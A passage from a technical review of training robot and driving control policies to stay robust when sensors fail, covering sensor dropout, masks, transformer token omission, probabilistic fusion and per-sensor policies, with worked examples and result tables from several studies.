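where *K_i* is the number of values in sensor *i*'s block. In their driving network, the camera's block made up 87.9% of the vector. Losing the camera therefore multiplies everything else by about 8.3, while losing everything except the camera multiplies the camera's values by only 1.14. The factor depends on how many numbers a sensor contributes and takes no account of how informative they are, so it is a crude correction.

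Random removal in effect trains a separate sub-policy for each combination, all sharing one set of weights. Nothing so far makes the sub-policies agree, so if the laser fails in the middle of a corner, the steering command could jump. Liu and colleagues therefore added an auxiliary loss that penalises disagreement:

$$L_{aux}=\lambda\sum_{s}\big(\mu_c(s)-\tilde\mu_{c^*}(s)\big)^2$$

Here *μ_c(s)* is the action in situation *s* with combination *c*, λ sets the penalty's strength, and the tilde marks a slowly updated copy of the policy. The combination *c\** has the highest estimated return over the current training batch, so the best sub-policy is the teacher for the others.

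This makes sense if the remaining sensors are enough for the task, but otherwise agreement with the teacher can be the wrong target. A car with no view ahead should slow down, yet the penalty pulls its speed towards that of a teacher with a view of the road. If the teacher passes obstacles on the left and right equally often, a sub-policy that can't detect the obstacle minimises its squared penalty by driving straight ahead.

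### Results on a simulated race track

Liu and colleagues tested the method in the racing simulator TORCS with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and NAF. The policy controlled steering and acceleration. Its inputs were ten numbers describing the car's own state, a laser scan of 19 distances, and a small colour image.

*High Dimensional Planning and Learning for Off-Road Driving* (Liu, 2017), the master's thesis that includes this work, gives the full scores from a test that added noise to the sensors. The policy trained with Sensor Dropout scored 25,400 with clean sensors and 22,900 with noisy ones, a drop of 9.8%. The alternative, a learned selector choosing between three single-sensor policies, dropped from 15,100 to 7,300, or by 51.7%.

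The contrast is large, but the selector never combines sensors, so the comparison mixes the benefit of fusion with the benefit of dropout. It also tests noise, which is a different problem from losing a sensor. A second test is more relevant because it blocked sensors at random. It treated the failures as already detected and rescaled the surviving inputs. An ordinary three-sensor policy did poorly, one trained with ordinary dropout did better, and one trained with Sensor Dropout did best. Policies trained without Sensor Dropout got much worse without the camera, while those trained with it could drive with both the camera and the laser blocked.

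That last result depends heavily on the task. The track had no other cars or obstacles, and the ten state numbers include the car's position and angle relative to the centre line, which is most of what a driver needs on an empty track. In traffic, the same numbers would contain no information about the car in front.

Liu and colleagues also measured how much the sub-policies' actions varied during the same drive:

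| Algorithm and action | No Sensor Dropout | Sensor Dropout | Sensor Dropout and auxiliary loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NAF, steering | 0.118 | 0.082 | 0.014 |
| NAF, acceleration | 0.456 | 0.047 | 0.019 |
| DDPG, steering | 0.333 | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| DDPG, acceleration | 0.571 | 0.043 | 0.014 |

In three of the four rows, random removal accounted for most of the reduction in variance. For steering with NAF, it removed only 30% of the variance, and the auxiliary loss removed most of the rest. Low variance means that the actions change less when a sensor fails, though they may still be poor actions. The final training score was slightly lower with Sensor Dropout than without it.

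### Why the policy should know what is missing

A small example shows what can go wrong when training removes a sensor without telling the policy. An estimator has to work out a quantity *x*, which has an average of 0 and a variance of 100. A camera measures *x* with an error variance of 1, and a lidar measures it with an error variance of 0.25. The estimator is linear, so it multiplies the camera reading by a weight *a*, multiplies the lidar reading by a weight *b*, and adds the results. If the errors are independent, its expected squared error is

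$$100(a+b-1)^2+a^2+0.25\,b^2 \quad\text{with both sensors,}$$

$$100(a-1)^2+a^2 \quad\text{with the lidar filled with zeros.}$$

Training without dropout minimises the first expression. The best weights are *a* = 1/5.01, or 0.20, and *b* = 4/5.01, or 0.80, where 5.01 is the sum of the inverse variances, 0.01 + 1 + 4. The error is 1/5.01, or 0.20. If the lidar then fails, the camera's weight is still 0.20, so the estimate is about a fifth of the true value and the error rises to 64.

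Training with the lidar removed half the time minimises the average of the two expressions. The weights should add up to about 1 when both sensors are present, and *a* should be about 1 when only the camera is. The only fixed weights that satisfy both conditions have *b* close to 0, and the exact solution is *a* = 0.980 and *b* = 0.020. The estimator tolerates the loss of the lidar because training has given the lidar almost no weight.

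With a mask, the estimator can use one pair of weights when the lidar is present and a single weight for the camera when the lidar is absent. Its error is then 0.20 with both sensors and 1/1.01, or 0.99, with the camera alone, the lowest possible in each case.

| Training | Error with both sensors | Error without lidar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No dropout | 0.20 | 64 |
| Lidar removed 1% of the time, no mask | 0.36 | 20 |
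| Lidar removed 10% of the time, no mask | 0.83 | 1.62 |
| Lidar removed 50% of the time, no mask | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Lidar removed 50% of the time, camera doubled when alone | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| Lidar removed 50% of the time, mask | 0.20 | 0.99 |

Without a mask, changing the drop rate improves one situation at the expense of the other, and no rate does well in both. The fifth row applies Liu and colleagues' rescaling factor, which is 2 when one of two equal-sized sensors is missing. It achieves most of the benefit of a full mask because rescaling the remaining sensor requires identifying the missing one. The mask also has to change the weights, because adding it as a third term in the sum would only shift the estimate by a constant, which would not help here.

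A nonlinear network can often infer the mask from the zeros. Real lidar readings in this example have a standard deviation of 10, so an exact zero is very unlikely. The two sensors normally differ by only about 1.1, so a camera reading of 7 beside a lidar reading of 0 almost certainly means that the lidar is missing. A network with a hidden layer can learn that rule and change how it weighs the camera. A missing image is even easier to detect, because thousands of exact zeros hardly ever occur by chance.

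If zero marks a missing joint angle, it can be mistaken for a real reading, because designers often rescale readings so that zero is the average value. *Multimodal representation models for prediction and control from partial information* (2019) avoids this by marking missing inputs with −2, which is outside the range of all the robot's rescaled signals.

In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023), a policy trained with noise on its first sensor learned to ignore that sensor. This was the right outcome because the sensor was uninformative and an ordinary policy was highly sensitive to it. The same adaptation would be harmful if the sensor were the machine's best one.

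A mask that marks missing data makes a better policy possible, but training may not find it. In *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026) trained simulated robot arms on colour images and depth maps, which give the distance to each point in view. Real depth cameras leave holes where they can't measure a distance, and a mask usually marks these pixels as invalid. With complete depth maps, the success rate for picking up a cube was about 10 points higher than with colour alone. When holes covered about 16% of the wrist camera's image, this benefit disappeared. Filling the holes from neighbouring pixels didn't help while the mask still marked them as invalid, but filling them and marking every pixel as valid restored most of the benefit.

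Rasool and colleagues conclude that a mask flagging part of every frame leads a policy to discount the whole stream, although they did not examine the network's internals. In the camera-lidar example, by contrast, half the training cases have a complete lidar reading. A reasonable working rule is to use the mask for whole-stream losses and fill small, constant gaps beforehand. A policy also seems to keep discounting the stream after training. When Rasool and colleagues gave complete depth data to policies trained on depth data with holes, success changed by at most 4.1 points in 26 comparisons, and no change was statistically significant.

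### Measuring how much a policy depends on a sensor

Liu and colleagues measured how much the action depends on each of two groups of inputs, one containing the car's state and laser and the other the camera. They took the gradient of the action with respect to each group, which measures how strongly the action responds to a small change in that group, and averaged the ratio of the gradients' sizes over many situations. A ratio of 1 means the action is equally sensitive to both groups. On the training track, Sensor Dropout lowered the ratio from 1.65 to 1.28 with NAF and from 1.46 to 1.17 with DDPG. On the test track, it lowered the ratio from 1.72 to 1.09 with NAF and from 1.47 to 1.17 with DDPG.

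Equal sensitivity isn't a good target in itself, because sensitivity measured with every sensor working doesn't predict what happens when one fails. For the linear estimator, the gradients are the weights. With both sensors working, the estimator with a mask has the same lidar-to-camera ratio, 4, as the one trained without dropout. When the lidar fails, the estimator with a mask copes as well as possible, while the other does badly.

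A more direct approach is to remove the sensor and measure how much performance drops, though the result depends on what replaces the missing data. Rasool and colleagues took policies trained with complete depth and replaced the depth input with either a blank map, which had the same typical distance at every pixel, or depth from a different scene. With three image encoders, the blank map lowered success by 40, 35 and 52 points, while depth from a different scene lowered it by 8, 30 and 33.

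The policies with blanked depth did 25 to 42 points worse than the specialists for this case, colour-only policies that had never had depth. By this comparison, only about 10 points of each drop came from missing information, and the rest came from reacting badly to a strange input. Rasool and colleagues prefer swapping in depth from another scene because it keeps the input realistic. However, this tests a slightly different condition from a dead sensor, because the policy gets misleading depth information rather than none.

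### Choosing what to remove, how often and for how long

The sampling rule determines which situations a policy practises. Peri and colleagues pick a random number of sensors, from one to *M* − 1, and then drop each of the chosen sensors with probability *p*. With four sensors, and *p* set to 0.5 for illustration, their rule compares with the other two as follows:

| Rule | A given sensor is absent | All four are present | Only one is left |
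| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each sensor dropped independently, 10% | 10% | 66% | 0.4% |
| Random subset, then each dropped with probability 0.5 | 25% | 29% | 4% |
| Every non-empty combination equally likely | 47% | 7% | 27% |

The last rule gives plenty of practice with a single sensor but very little with the full set, and this gets worse as sensors are added. With ten, the full set would come up once in 1,023 draws. A network with a mask and unlimited capacity should eventually learn the best policy for each combination, however often each is drawn. In a real network the combinations share limited weights and training time, so it makes sense to practise the full set often, as well as the failures likely in use.

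Few studies directly compare removal rates. *SLA* (2026) varied how often training removed the robot's state readings, using 50 tasks from the RoboTwin benchmark. The average success rate was 38.1% with no removal, 79.2% with 25% removal, 53.9% with 50%, 61.9% with 75%, and 56.7% when training never included the readings. *SLA* removed the readings to stop the policy from using the robot's state as a shortcut and ignoring the scene, so these results don't measure robustness to a failed sensor. They do suggest that moderate removal can help even when no sensor fails. The dip at 50% is hard to explain by the removal rate alone and may partly reflect variation between training runs.

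How long each removal lasts matters most for policies with memory. If training drops a sensor independently at each step with probability 0.3, the average outage lasts 1.4 steps, and the chance that the sensor is missing for all of any given ten steps is about six in a million. At ten steps a second, the policy will almost never encounter a one-second outage, so it can learn to rely on the previous reading instead. Removing the sensor for a whole episode exposes the policy to long outages, but not to the sensor failing or returning partway through.

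Training can simulate sensor failures with a two-state random process, in which each sensor switches between working and failed. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) did this for road sensors. In one scenario, a working sensor failed with probability 0.1% at each step and a failed one recovered with probability 0.5%. Outages therefore lasted 200 steps on average, and each sensor was down a sixth of the time. Controllers trained with failures became quite robust to them.

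In reinforcement learning, the length of an outage also changes the situations a policy encounters. A car that loses lidar for one step stays close to where it would have been with it, but a car that loses lidar for a whole episode drifts into the positions a camera-only driver gets into and has to learn to recover from them. Imitation learning from recordings doesn't offer this practice, no matter how sensors are removed during training, because the demonstrator had full information and so the data contain few of the mistakes a partly blind policy would make.

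It is better not to drop combinations of sensors that the task requires, because the policy is still trained to produce the right action but can only learn to guess it from what usually happens. Peri and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the remaining sensors are sufficient, and that policy learning could suffer where they are not. Sensors that share a cable or a power supply should sometimes be dropped together, because they will fail together. Training can also drop parts of the sensor data smaller than a whole sensor's readings. *Masked Sensory-Temporal Attention for Sensor Generalization in Quadruped Locomotion* (2024) splits a four-legged robot's body readings over time into small pieces and masks a random portion of them.

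The written instruction given to a vision-language-action model differs from its sensor inputs because it specifies the goal, which no sensor measures. Images from halfway through closing a zipper can look just like images from halfway through opening it. If one network learns both tasks and the instruction is removed during training, similar images are paired with pulls in opposite directions, and nothing in the images explains the difference. There is little reason to remove instructions unless the robot will have to work without them.

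### Removing the dominant modality

In October 2026, Shikada and colleagues proposed Targeted Modality Dropout, which removes the modality a policy depends on most rather than removing modalities at random. They tested it on a two-armed robot that received images from three cameras, a written instruction, and measurements of its motor currents, which indicate contact forces.

The robot's policy is a transformer, a network that represents its inputs as a set of vectors called tokens. When computing an action, it gives each token an attention weight that determines how much the token contributes. Shikada and colleagues define the dependence on a modality, *p_m*, as the share of attention that its tokens receive, averaged over the layers and attention heads of the part of the network that computes actions. The three shares add up to 1. Each training step then proceeds as follows:

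1. Take the modality that had the largest share at the previous step.
2. In each training example, independently, set all of that modality's tokens to zero with probability ρ.
3. Compute the actions and the new attention shares.
4. Update the network to reduce the total loss

$$L=L_{task}-\lambda H(p),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_m p_m\ln p_m$$

The entropy *H* is highest when each modality receives a third of the attention, so the second term, with weight λ = 0.001, rewards balanced attention. The probability ρ starts at zero, reaches 0.6 by step 60,000, and falls back to zero between steps 240,000 and 300,000, so training finishes with every input present.

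Shikada and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training and with a control that chose at random which modality to drop, using the same schedule but no entropy term. In the vision-loss test, all three cameras went blank together for a random tenth of the action chunks. Each entry is the number of successes in five trials.

| Task | Ordinary, all inputs | Targeted, all inputs | Random, all inputs | Ordinary, vision loss | Targeted, vision loss |
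| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stand a bottle up | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Close a zipper | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open a zipper | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Fold a towel | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Throw away paper | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pull out a plug | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Total out of 30 | 14 | 15 | 4 | 2 | 15 |

Without vision, the targeted policy's total was 15, while the ordinary policy's total collapsed. The random control scored only 4 with all sensors working, so Shikada and colleagues did not test it without vision.

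The overall difference under vision loss is too large to attribute to chance, but the results for single tasks are weak evidence. Five successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%. Single-task results also moved in both directions while the total stayed at 15. The plug rose from 3 to 5, for example, and losing vision is unlikely to have made that task easier. The targeted policy failed to grasp the zipper's pull tab in every trial, so it never closed the zipper. Shikada and colleagues suggest that reduced dependence on vision may have harmed precise grasping, but they have not established this.

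The targeted policy may have succeeded mainly by avoiding a violent movement until the next chunk, which had vision nine times out of ten. When a chunk computed without vision arrived, the targeted policy's commands jumped by 0.022 on average, in arbitrary units, compared with 0.039 for the ordinary policy. For chunks computed with vision, the jumps were 0.010 and 0.012. The targeted policy probably did not learn to carry out these tasks blind, because with the cameras blank it had only the instruction and the motor currents, and neither gives the position of a bottle. It might therefore fail during a long outage, which Shikada and colleagues did not test.

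The attention shares are also difficult to interpret. The entropy term alone brought them to 0.29 for language, 0.37 for vision and 0.34 for motor currents before any dropout began. They ended training at the same values, while vision's share in the random control ended at 0.95. But attention is a disputed measure of reliance. A token can receive a lot of attention and contribute little, because its effect also depends on the values it carries and on what later layers do with them. Part of the network also mixes language and vision before attention is measured, so the tokens counted as language contain visual information and vice versa. Because the loss rewards balanced attention, balanced attention is weak evidence that the policy uses its inputs evenly. Swapping in images from another scene, as Rasool and colleagues did with depth, would be a better check.

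### Why random removal failed here and worked elsewhere

Random removal worked on the race track and on the walking robot Cassie. Peri and colleagues isolated its effect in simulated manipulation by training the same network with and without it. When one of four colour or depth streams was missing, average success at picking up a cube was 86% with random removal and 17% without. For stacking cubes, the averages were 82% and 15%.

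Shikada and colleagues' two-armed robot is a harder case for several reasons. No other sensor could replace its cameras, whereas on the race track and on Cassie the remaining sensors held most of the information the task needed. Shikada and colleagues only set the tokens to zero, while Liu and colleagues' policy had rescaled inputs and Cassie's had a memory and a mask. Cassie's policy also had a billion simulated steps of reinforcement learning in which to learn to act without the missing sensors, while the two-armed robot's policy had 100 demonstrations per task, all recorded with working cameras.

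None of this explains why targeted removal did so much better than random removal on the same robot, because both policies had the same sensors, demonstrations and dropout schedule, and both replaced removed inputs with zeros. Too much practice without vision can't explain the random policy's worse result either, because that policy lost vision less often. During the dropout phase, the targeted method chose vision for removal in 51% of steps and the random control in 33%. At the peak dropout rate of 0.6, this removed vision from about 31% of training examples with the targeted method and 20% with the control.

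Three explanations remain. The first is the entropy term, which only the targeted policy had. The second is how often each policy lost its instruction during training. The targeted method chose language as the candidate for dropping in 5% of steps and the control in 33%, so at the peak dropout rate the control lost its instruction in about one example in five. The third is chance in training. The comparison appears to use one trained policy per method, so a single poor training run would affect all 30 trials.

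Shikada and colleagues say they can't attribute the gap to the selection rule alone, and they plan to test it separately from the entropy term. A random control that keeps the entropy term and never removes the instruction would be especially informative if they train each version several times. Until then, the result of 4 out of 30 is a reason to test a policy with all its sensors working after training it with random removal, but not to abandon the technique.

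## Choosing a network that can run on any subset of sensors

Random removal gives a policy practice with missing sensors, but the network's structure determines how the policy handles an absent input. Peri and colleagues trained two kinds of network for simulated manipulation, both with random sensor removal. One joined the sensors' features into a single vector and blanked the missing ones, much as in Sensor Dropout. The other was a transformer that left the missing ones out. The transformer's success rate was on average 93% higher over three tasks.

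### Joining the features into one vector

The simplest design is concatenation, which joins the encoders' outputs into one long vector. Many driving systems do this on a bird's-eye-view grid, joining camera and lidar features cell by cell. The next layer has separate weights for each position in the joined vector, so it can't run if part of the vector is missing. Designers usually fill the gap with zeros.

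Replacing a missing sensor's features with zeros is rarely neutral, because the network may get the same zeros from a working sensor that detects a clear road. Suppose a network has a camera feature and a lidar feature, each 1 if its sensor detects an obstacle and 0 if not. One unit adds the two features and triggers braking if the total is above 1.5, which requires both sensors to detect the obstacle. If the lidar fails and zero replaces its feature, the total can't exceed 1, so the car won't brake even when the camera detects an obstacle. A mask that marks which sensors are present fixes this if the network learns to add 1 to the total whenever the lidar is absent, because the camera can then trigger the brakes alone.

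The effect of zeroing also depends on where the zeros go. Zeroing the camera's features removes its contribution to the next layer, while zeroing the image sends a black picture through the encoder, which will generally produce the features of a very dark scene.

*DC-Ada* (2026) uses a fixed vector for teams of robots with different sensors, and fills the missing segments with constants chosen to represent "no information". The constants stay within the normal range, so they don't destabilise the shared policy. The network can also easily detect a constant segment. The mask can also come directly from the hardware. *RAPID* (2026) updates its mask whenever a USB sensor connects or disconnects, without waiting for data to be late. This detects an unplugged sensor but not a frozen one, which stays connected.

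With concatenation, the first shared layer grows with every added sensor. *Sensor Fusion for Robot Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which used three lidars, also tried summing the sensors' features, which keeps the shared layers the same size. A missing sensor adds nothing to the sum, but this makes the sum smaller than those the later layers were trained on. The network therefore still needs either rescaling or training with sensors missing.

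### Leaving a token out

A transformer can take any number of tokens, so a missing sensor's token can simply be left out. In each attention step, the network computes a score *s* for each token, turns the scores into weights *w*, and takes a weighted average of the tokens' contents *v*:

$$h=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{present}} w_i v_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{present}} e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose a camera has a score of 2 and two other sensors have scores of 1 each. Their weights are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. If the camera's token is left out, the other two get 0.5 each. If a blank token with a score of 0 stays in the camera's place, it takes 16% of the weight and contributes nothing, so the average shrinks.

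Language transformers number their tokens because word order matters. A transformer for sensors does not need the numbers, so a missing token leaves no gap in a sequence. Most designs instead add a learned label to each token to identify its sensor. Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, went further and fed each input to its own copy of the same small network, with no fixed position for any copy. Their policies still worked when the inputs were shuffled several times during an episode.

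*Masked Sensory-Temporal Attention for Sensor Generalization in Quadruped Locomotion* provides the best direct comparison between removing tokens and replacing them. Its policy for a four-legged robot takes 49 readings at each of 15 time steps and turns each reading into a token, for a total of 735. One version removed random tokens in both training and testing, while another replaced them with a learned placeholder. The scores below are average rewards in simulation, as a share of what a teacher policy earned with access to the simulator's true state.

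| Share of readings missing | Tokens left out | Placeholder tokens | Recurrent network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| 25% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The placeholder version did worst when no sensors were missing, probably because its training always included placeholders. The version without placeholders had also never trained on the full set of sensors, but it still performed well with all of them present.

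The drawback of attention is that its computation grows with the square of the number of tokens. To run on the robot's own computer, the policy used fewer sensors and a shorter history, which cut the number of tokens by 71%. It performed poorly until further training adapted its output layers, and then ran at 150 Hz.

### The robust multimodal encoder

Peri and colleagues used the same idea for cameras in their robust multimodal encoder. Four convolutional layers turn each colour or depth image into a single token of 512 numbers. Splitting each image into many tokens would make attention require more computation. The encoder adds the sensor's label to each token, and a two-layer transformer combines the tokens with a summary token that is always present. The policy receives only the output for the summary token, which has the same size whichever sensors are working. The random-subset rule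 removes sensors during training but always leaves at least one.

Joint sensors needed different treatment because training was unstable when each body sensor had its own token. On a simulated walking task, one run in five succeeded with 16 attention heads, and none did with four or eight. Peri and colleagues suspect that it is hard to expand a sensor's two to seven numbers into a useful token of 512 numbers. Reinforcement learning may also contribute to the instability, because the four-legged robot's policy had a token for every reading and trained well by imitating its teacher.

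The encoder joins all the body readings into one vector, adds a mask entry for each sensor, and uses a small network to turn the result into a single token. It leaves out tokens only when cameras are missing. The results of the walking experiments therefore reflect how well the mask works, while those of the manipulation experiments reflect how well the encoder handles missing tokens.

Walker is a simulated two-legged figure with seven sensors on its torso, thighs, legs and feet. With all of them working, ordinary policies scored 900 to 950 on four walking and running tasks. Peri and colleagues then removed one sensor at a time. Filling in zeros for the missing readings worked when the lost sensor hardly mattered, but the most damaging loss left a score 5 to 20 times lower than the least damaging one. A learned imputation network, which predicted the missing value from the previous ten states,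 raised both the average and the worst scores. The robust encoder did better still and kept its average high on every task.

On a simulated version of Cassie, zero filling did not produce a usable policy, and learned imputation scored far below the robust encoder. The imputed values were accurate for the first 5 to 10 steps but got much worse around steps 15 to 20, and the robot fell by about step 250. Peri and colleagues think that small errors led the robot into postures the imputation network had rarely seen. A longer history didn't make a significant difference.

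These comparisons are biased towards the robust encoder, because the ordinary policies weren't trained with missing sensors. In a further test on Walker, the ordinary policies were trained from the start with missing readings either set to zero or imputed. Both versions became more robust but still performed well below the encoder on average, so training with missing sensors alone doesn't explain the encoder's advantage.

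The table shows how many seconds the real Cassie robot took to walk eight feet and to turn a full circle. A robot moving exactly as commanded would take 9.7 seconds for the walk and 24 seconds for the turn.

| Failed joint encoders | Ordinary policy, walk | Robust encoder, walk | Ordinary policy, turn | Robust encoder, turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.0 | 10.1 | 25.0 | 25.1 |
| Left shin | Fell | 9.3 | Fell | 25.2 |
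| Right shin | Fell | 9.2 | Fell | 25.4 |
| Left tarsus | 12.0 | 7.8 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| Right tarsus | 13.0 | 8.1 | 32.5 | 26.9 |
| Both shins | Fell | 8.7 | Fell | 25.4 |
| All four | Fell | 7.7 | Fell | 25.4 |

With only two trials per entry, small differences between times mean little, but the pattern of falls is clear. With all four encoders missing, the robust policy walked about 27% faster than commanded. All four encoders are on joints that have no motors, so the test didn't include the hardest failures. The policy also received a correct mask, so it didn't have to infer which sensor had failed.

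**Manipulation with missing cameras.** The simulated arm in the ManiSkill2 benchmark had four visual streams: colour and depth from its own viewpoint and from a fixed camera. The table gives the average success rate with one stream missing. The "reconstruction" policy was trained with sensor removal and also learned to reconstruct the missing images.

| Task | Ordinary policy, nothing missing | Robust encoder without removal in training | Reconstruction | Robust encoder |
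| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up a cube | 100% | 17% | 72% | 86% |
| Pick up a household object | 83% | 18% | 62% | 79% |
| Stack cubes | 96% | 15% | 72% | 82% |
| Open a drawer | 81% | 19% | 70% | 79% |
| Open a door | 76% | 28% | 65% | 77% |

The second column of results shows that the network's structure is not enough on its own. The network can run with any token missing, but it performs badly if it wasn't trained with tokens missing.

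In a harder test, the arm had access to only one of the four visual streams, along with its body readings. The robust encoder kept about 70 to 80% of the performance it had with all sensors, and its success rate was nearly twice that of the reconstruction policy. It did better with the fixed camera than with the arm's own view. A comparison with policies trained on each single view would help show how much of the 20 to 30% loss comes from missing information.

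The encoder raised the number of trainable parameters from 5 million to 7.2 million. Training time rose from 13 to 20 hours for picking up a cube and from 25 to 32 hours for stacking cubes. It stayed close to 70 hours for Cassie and rose from 1 to 3.1 hours for Walker.

*CoRE-VLA* (2026) applies a related idea to a vision-language-action model. The model has sub-networks that specialise in particular sensors, and it switches them on or off depending on which sensors are available.

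### Multiplying the sensors' estimates

In another design, each encoder outputs a probability distribution, which includes a best estimate and a measure of uncertainty that attention weights don't provide. The network multiplies these distributions together, leaving out those of missing sensors, just as the belief update does.

The product is easy to compute if each distribution is Gaussian, with mean *μ_i* and variance *σ_i²*:

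$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}=\sum_i\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2},\qquad \mu=\sigma^2\sum_i\frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}$$

The sums include the available sensors and a prior, a default distribution that usually has mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose a robot needs to estimate how far a peg is from a hole. The camera's estimate is 1.2 with variance 0.25, and the force sensor's is 0.6 with variance 0.2. The inverse variances are 4 for the camera, 5 for the force sensor and 1 for the prior.

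| Inputs used | Mean | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera and force | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Camera only | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Force only | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Force, with a blank camera left in | 0.30 | 0.10 |

When a sensor drops out, the variance rises, as it should. The last row shows what happens if the camera's encoder outputs an estimate of 0 with its usual variance when given a blank image. The result is wrong and too certain, so the network needs a signal indicating which distribution to drop.

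The formula assumes that the sensors' errors are independent, so two cameras with the same view and the same glare would count as two separate pieces of evidence. The encoders also learn their own variances, which can be far too small. If the camera's variance were 0.0025, the force sensor would have only 1.2% of the weight. Its estimate would then hardly affect the result during training, so training would do little to make its encoder accurate. *How to Sense the World* (Vasco, Yin and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the problem of overconfident experts, which particularly affects sensors that deliver few numbers.

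The crossmodal compensation model in *Detect, Reject, Correct* (Lee, Tan and colleagues, 2020) uses such a product to combine colour images, depth, force and the position and speed of the robot's hand into a state of 128 numbers. The model learns to reconstruct its inputs and to predict things such as whether the hand is about to make contact. At each training step, it also computes the state with either colour, depth or force removed, and a penalty on the squared distance between the two states pulls this partial state towards the full one. A policy then learns to act on the full state through reinforcement learning. In use, the model compares each input with its reconstruction and, if an input looks corrupted, drops that input's distribution from the product.

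Lee and colleagues tested the models on a simulated peg insertion with 1 mm of clearance. They trained three policies per model and ran each policy 50 times per condition. With clean inputs, the success rate was 96.7%.

| Corrupted sensor | Corrupted input kept | Corrupted input dropped | Dropped, but no distance penalty in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour image | 29.3% | 80.7% | 0.7% |
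| Depth | 0.7% | 82.0% | 3.3% |
| Force | 81.3% | 78.0% | 30.0% |

The last column shows that without the distance penalty, the policy failed almost every time it lost colour or depth. The model could still drop a distribution and compute a valid product, but the policy had learned to act on full states, and the partial states were too different. The product lets the model compute a state from any set of sensors, but the policy also needs something like the distance penalty to make that state usable.

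Dropping corrupted force readings did slightly more harm than keeping them, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the policies may largely have ignored force. Force readings were still useful as a backup, because a model built without them succeeded only 44.7% of the time when it dropped corrupted depth readings. The experiment covered one task with one corrupted sensor at a time, and the hand's position and speed were always correct.

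### A separate policy for each sensor

Each sensor can also have a complete policy of its own. When a sensor fails, the other policies are unaffected, and the system only has to ignore the action proposed by that sensor's policy. The difficulty is choosing among the proposed actions. Averaging them is dangerous if one policy steers left around an obstacle and another steers right.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2023) present PolicyFuser in *Multi-modal policy fusion for end-to-end autonomous driving*. The system uses reinforcement learning to give each sensor's action a Q-value, which estimates the total future reward from taking that action. It selects the action with the highest Q-value as the primary decision, then a further module fine-tunes that decision using the other actions. In the driving simulator CARLA, PolicyFuser had the highest driving scores of the methods compared, and Huang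 and colleagues report that it also handled sensor failures very well.

Even with this rule, it is safer to mask out a sensor that is known to have failed. The rule can be relied on to reject a broken sensor's action only if the Q-values are accurate for broken inputs. If a black image resembles an empty road at night, the camera's policy may propose full speed, and that action may have a high Q-value.

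Separate policies also can't combine readings before deciding. A camera may recognise a pedestrian but measure the distance poorly, while a lidar may measure the distance without recognising the pedestrian. The right braking point depends on both what the object is and how far away it is. In Liu's race-track experiments, a selector that learned to choose among three single-sensor policies scored far below a policy that combined the sensors, even with clean readings.

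Some newer methods combine the policies' preferences without picking a winner. They use diffusion policies, which start from a random action sequence and remove the noise in small steps. *Modality-Composable Diffusion Policy via Inference-Time Distribution-level Composition* (2025) treats each sensor's policy as a distribution over action sequences and approximates the product of these distributions:

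$$p(\tau\mid c_1,\dots,c_n)\;\propto\;p(\tau\mid c_1)\,p(\tau\mid c_2)\cdots p(\tau\mid c_n)$$

Here *τ* is the action sequence and *c_i* is the input from sensor *i*. In practice, the method takes a weighted sum of the policies' noise estimates at each step. If the camera policy allows passing on either side and the lidar policy allows only the left, the product favours the left. The policies can be trained separately, and the factor for a failed sensor can be left out of the product.

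*Multi-Modal Manipulation via Multi-Modal Policy Consensus* (2025) learns how much weight to give each sensor's policy, so touch can dominate during contact and vision when the arm moves freely. The method can also add a policy for a new sensor without retraining the old ones.

*Factorizing Diffusion Policies for Observation Modality Prioritization* (2025) splits control between a base policy, which uses only the sensors that the designer ranks first, and a second policy, which uses every sensor to correct the base policy. On real robots with blocked cameras, policies that ranked proprioception above vision did about five times as well as ordinary diffusion policies, which failed badly. But the designer has to guess in advance which sensors will be reliable, and this protection is lost if a sensor used by the base policy fails.

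### One representation that each sensor can produce

The idea behind the distance penalty in the crossmodal compensation model can be used in a more general design. If every sensor can produce nearly the same internal representation, the policy shouldn't be affected much by which sensors are working.

Vasco and colleagues developed this idea in a model called MUSE. It first compresses each sensor's data into a separate code, whose size the designer sets for that sensor, so that a large image doesn't crowd out a small sound signal. It then combines the codes into a shared state by multiplying Gaussian distributions. During training, MUSE computes this state from all the sensors and also from every smaller combination, and a penalty keeps the results similar:

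$$\frac{\delta}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\mathrm{KL}^{\star}\big(q(z\mid \text{all sensors})\,\|\,q(z\mid \text{combination } d)\big)$$

*KL* measures the difference between two distributions, *D* is the set of smaller combinations, and *δ* sets the strength of the penalty. After this training, a policy learns to act on states computed from all the sensors. In the tests, it had to act with sensors missing, without further training.

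Vasco and colleagues used two games that provide images and sound. In Pendulum, the policy swings a pendulum upright, and its tip emits a tone whose pitch and loudness change as it moves. In Hyperhot, the policy shoots enemies and avoids bullets, all of which make sounds. An earlier version of the work, *How to Sense the World* (2021), reports the scores, averaged over ten training runs. Higher scores are better, so −1 is better than −6.

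| Game and available input | Direct policy | Direct policy with random removal | Product without separate codes | MUSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum, both | −1.29 | −1.16 | −1.03 | −0.93 |
| Pendulum, image only | −1.28 | −1.28 | −1.20 | −1.47 |
| Pendulum, sound only | −6.17 | −5.97 | −5.15 | −3.30 |
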